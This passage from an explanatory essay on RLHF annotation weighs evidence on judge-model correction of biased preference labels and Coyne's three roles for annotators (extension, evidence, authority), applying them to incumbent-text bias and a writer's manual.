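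That is a large difference, but the researchers constructed the biased labels themselves, from questions for which they already had a least biased answer, rather than collecting them from annotators. They also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong. For the 21 biases the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, models improved by over 80 percentage points relative to standard training, but for the four where its accuracy was below 55%, they improved by one point at most. The experiment shows that downweighting works when a judge can recognize the error, but not that a judge can do so in ordinary preference labels, where there may be no correct answer to compare with.

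Horter and colleagues acknowledge "the risk of paternalism when we allow an LLM to determine truth", but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found them less rational. This is a good defense for errors of logic but a much weaker one for a preference for the incumbent, which may be an error or may reflect a wish for consistency or trust in a pharmacist's approval. Bernheim and Rangel would want evidence that the annotator misunderstood the options, which an AI judge's opinion of the chosen answer doesn't provide.

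### Why the annotators were asked

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers ask annotators for judgments for three different reasons and often mix them up.

| Role | What annotators contribute | May the developer overrule them? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The judgments the developer would make with more time | Freely |
| Evidence | Information about facts, or about what a community thinks | Only with better evidence |
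| Authority | Decisions made on behalf of the public | Not just because it disagrees |

When annotators stand in for the developer's own judgment, the developer decides what a label should mean. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A developer who wants chatbots to leave existing text alone can say so in the guidelines, and one who doesn't can correct labels that favor the incumbent without overruling anyone else's wishes.

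When annotators supply evidence about facts, their judgments are useful because they are independent. A mark showing which answer the company already trusts makes them less independent, so the developer should hide it and add the company's own evidence separately. When annotators supply evidence about a community's views, the developer should be more careful about filtering labels. Coyne recommends a representative group of annotators and a record of how opinion divides. Keeping only the labels that stay the same across presentations could make the group less representative and distort that record.

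The authority role limits the developer most. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, and thinks they can have authority only as a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. If such a group knows which policy is current and votes to keep it, a developer who downweights those votes as biased defeats the purpose of asking. The developer can still make sure the presentation is accurate and let the group decide how much continuity should count.

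Coyne recommends different procedures for different qualities of an answer: usually extension for style, evidence for the accuracy of a drug dose, and authority for a chatbot's handling of political controversies. One project might therefore correct for the incumbent shift in labels about tone but not in votes on political questions.

The writer with the manual doesn't fit any of these roles well. They have the final say because the document is theirs, not because they stand in for the developer or represent the public. A chatbot working on that manual should keep "cold store" if the writer wants it, but the writer's choice is poor evidence of which paragraph other people would prefer.
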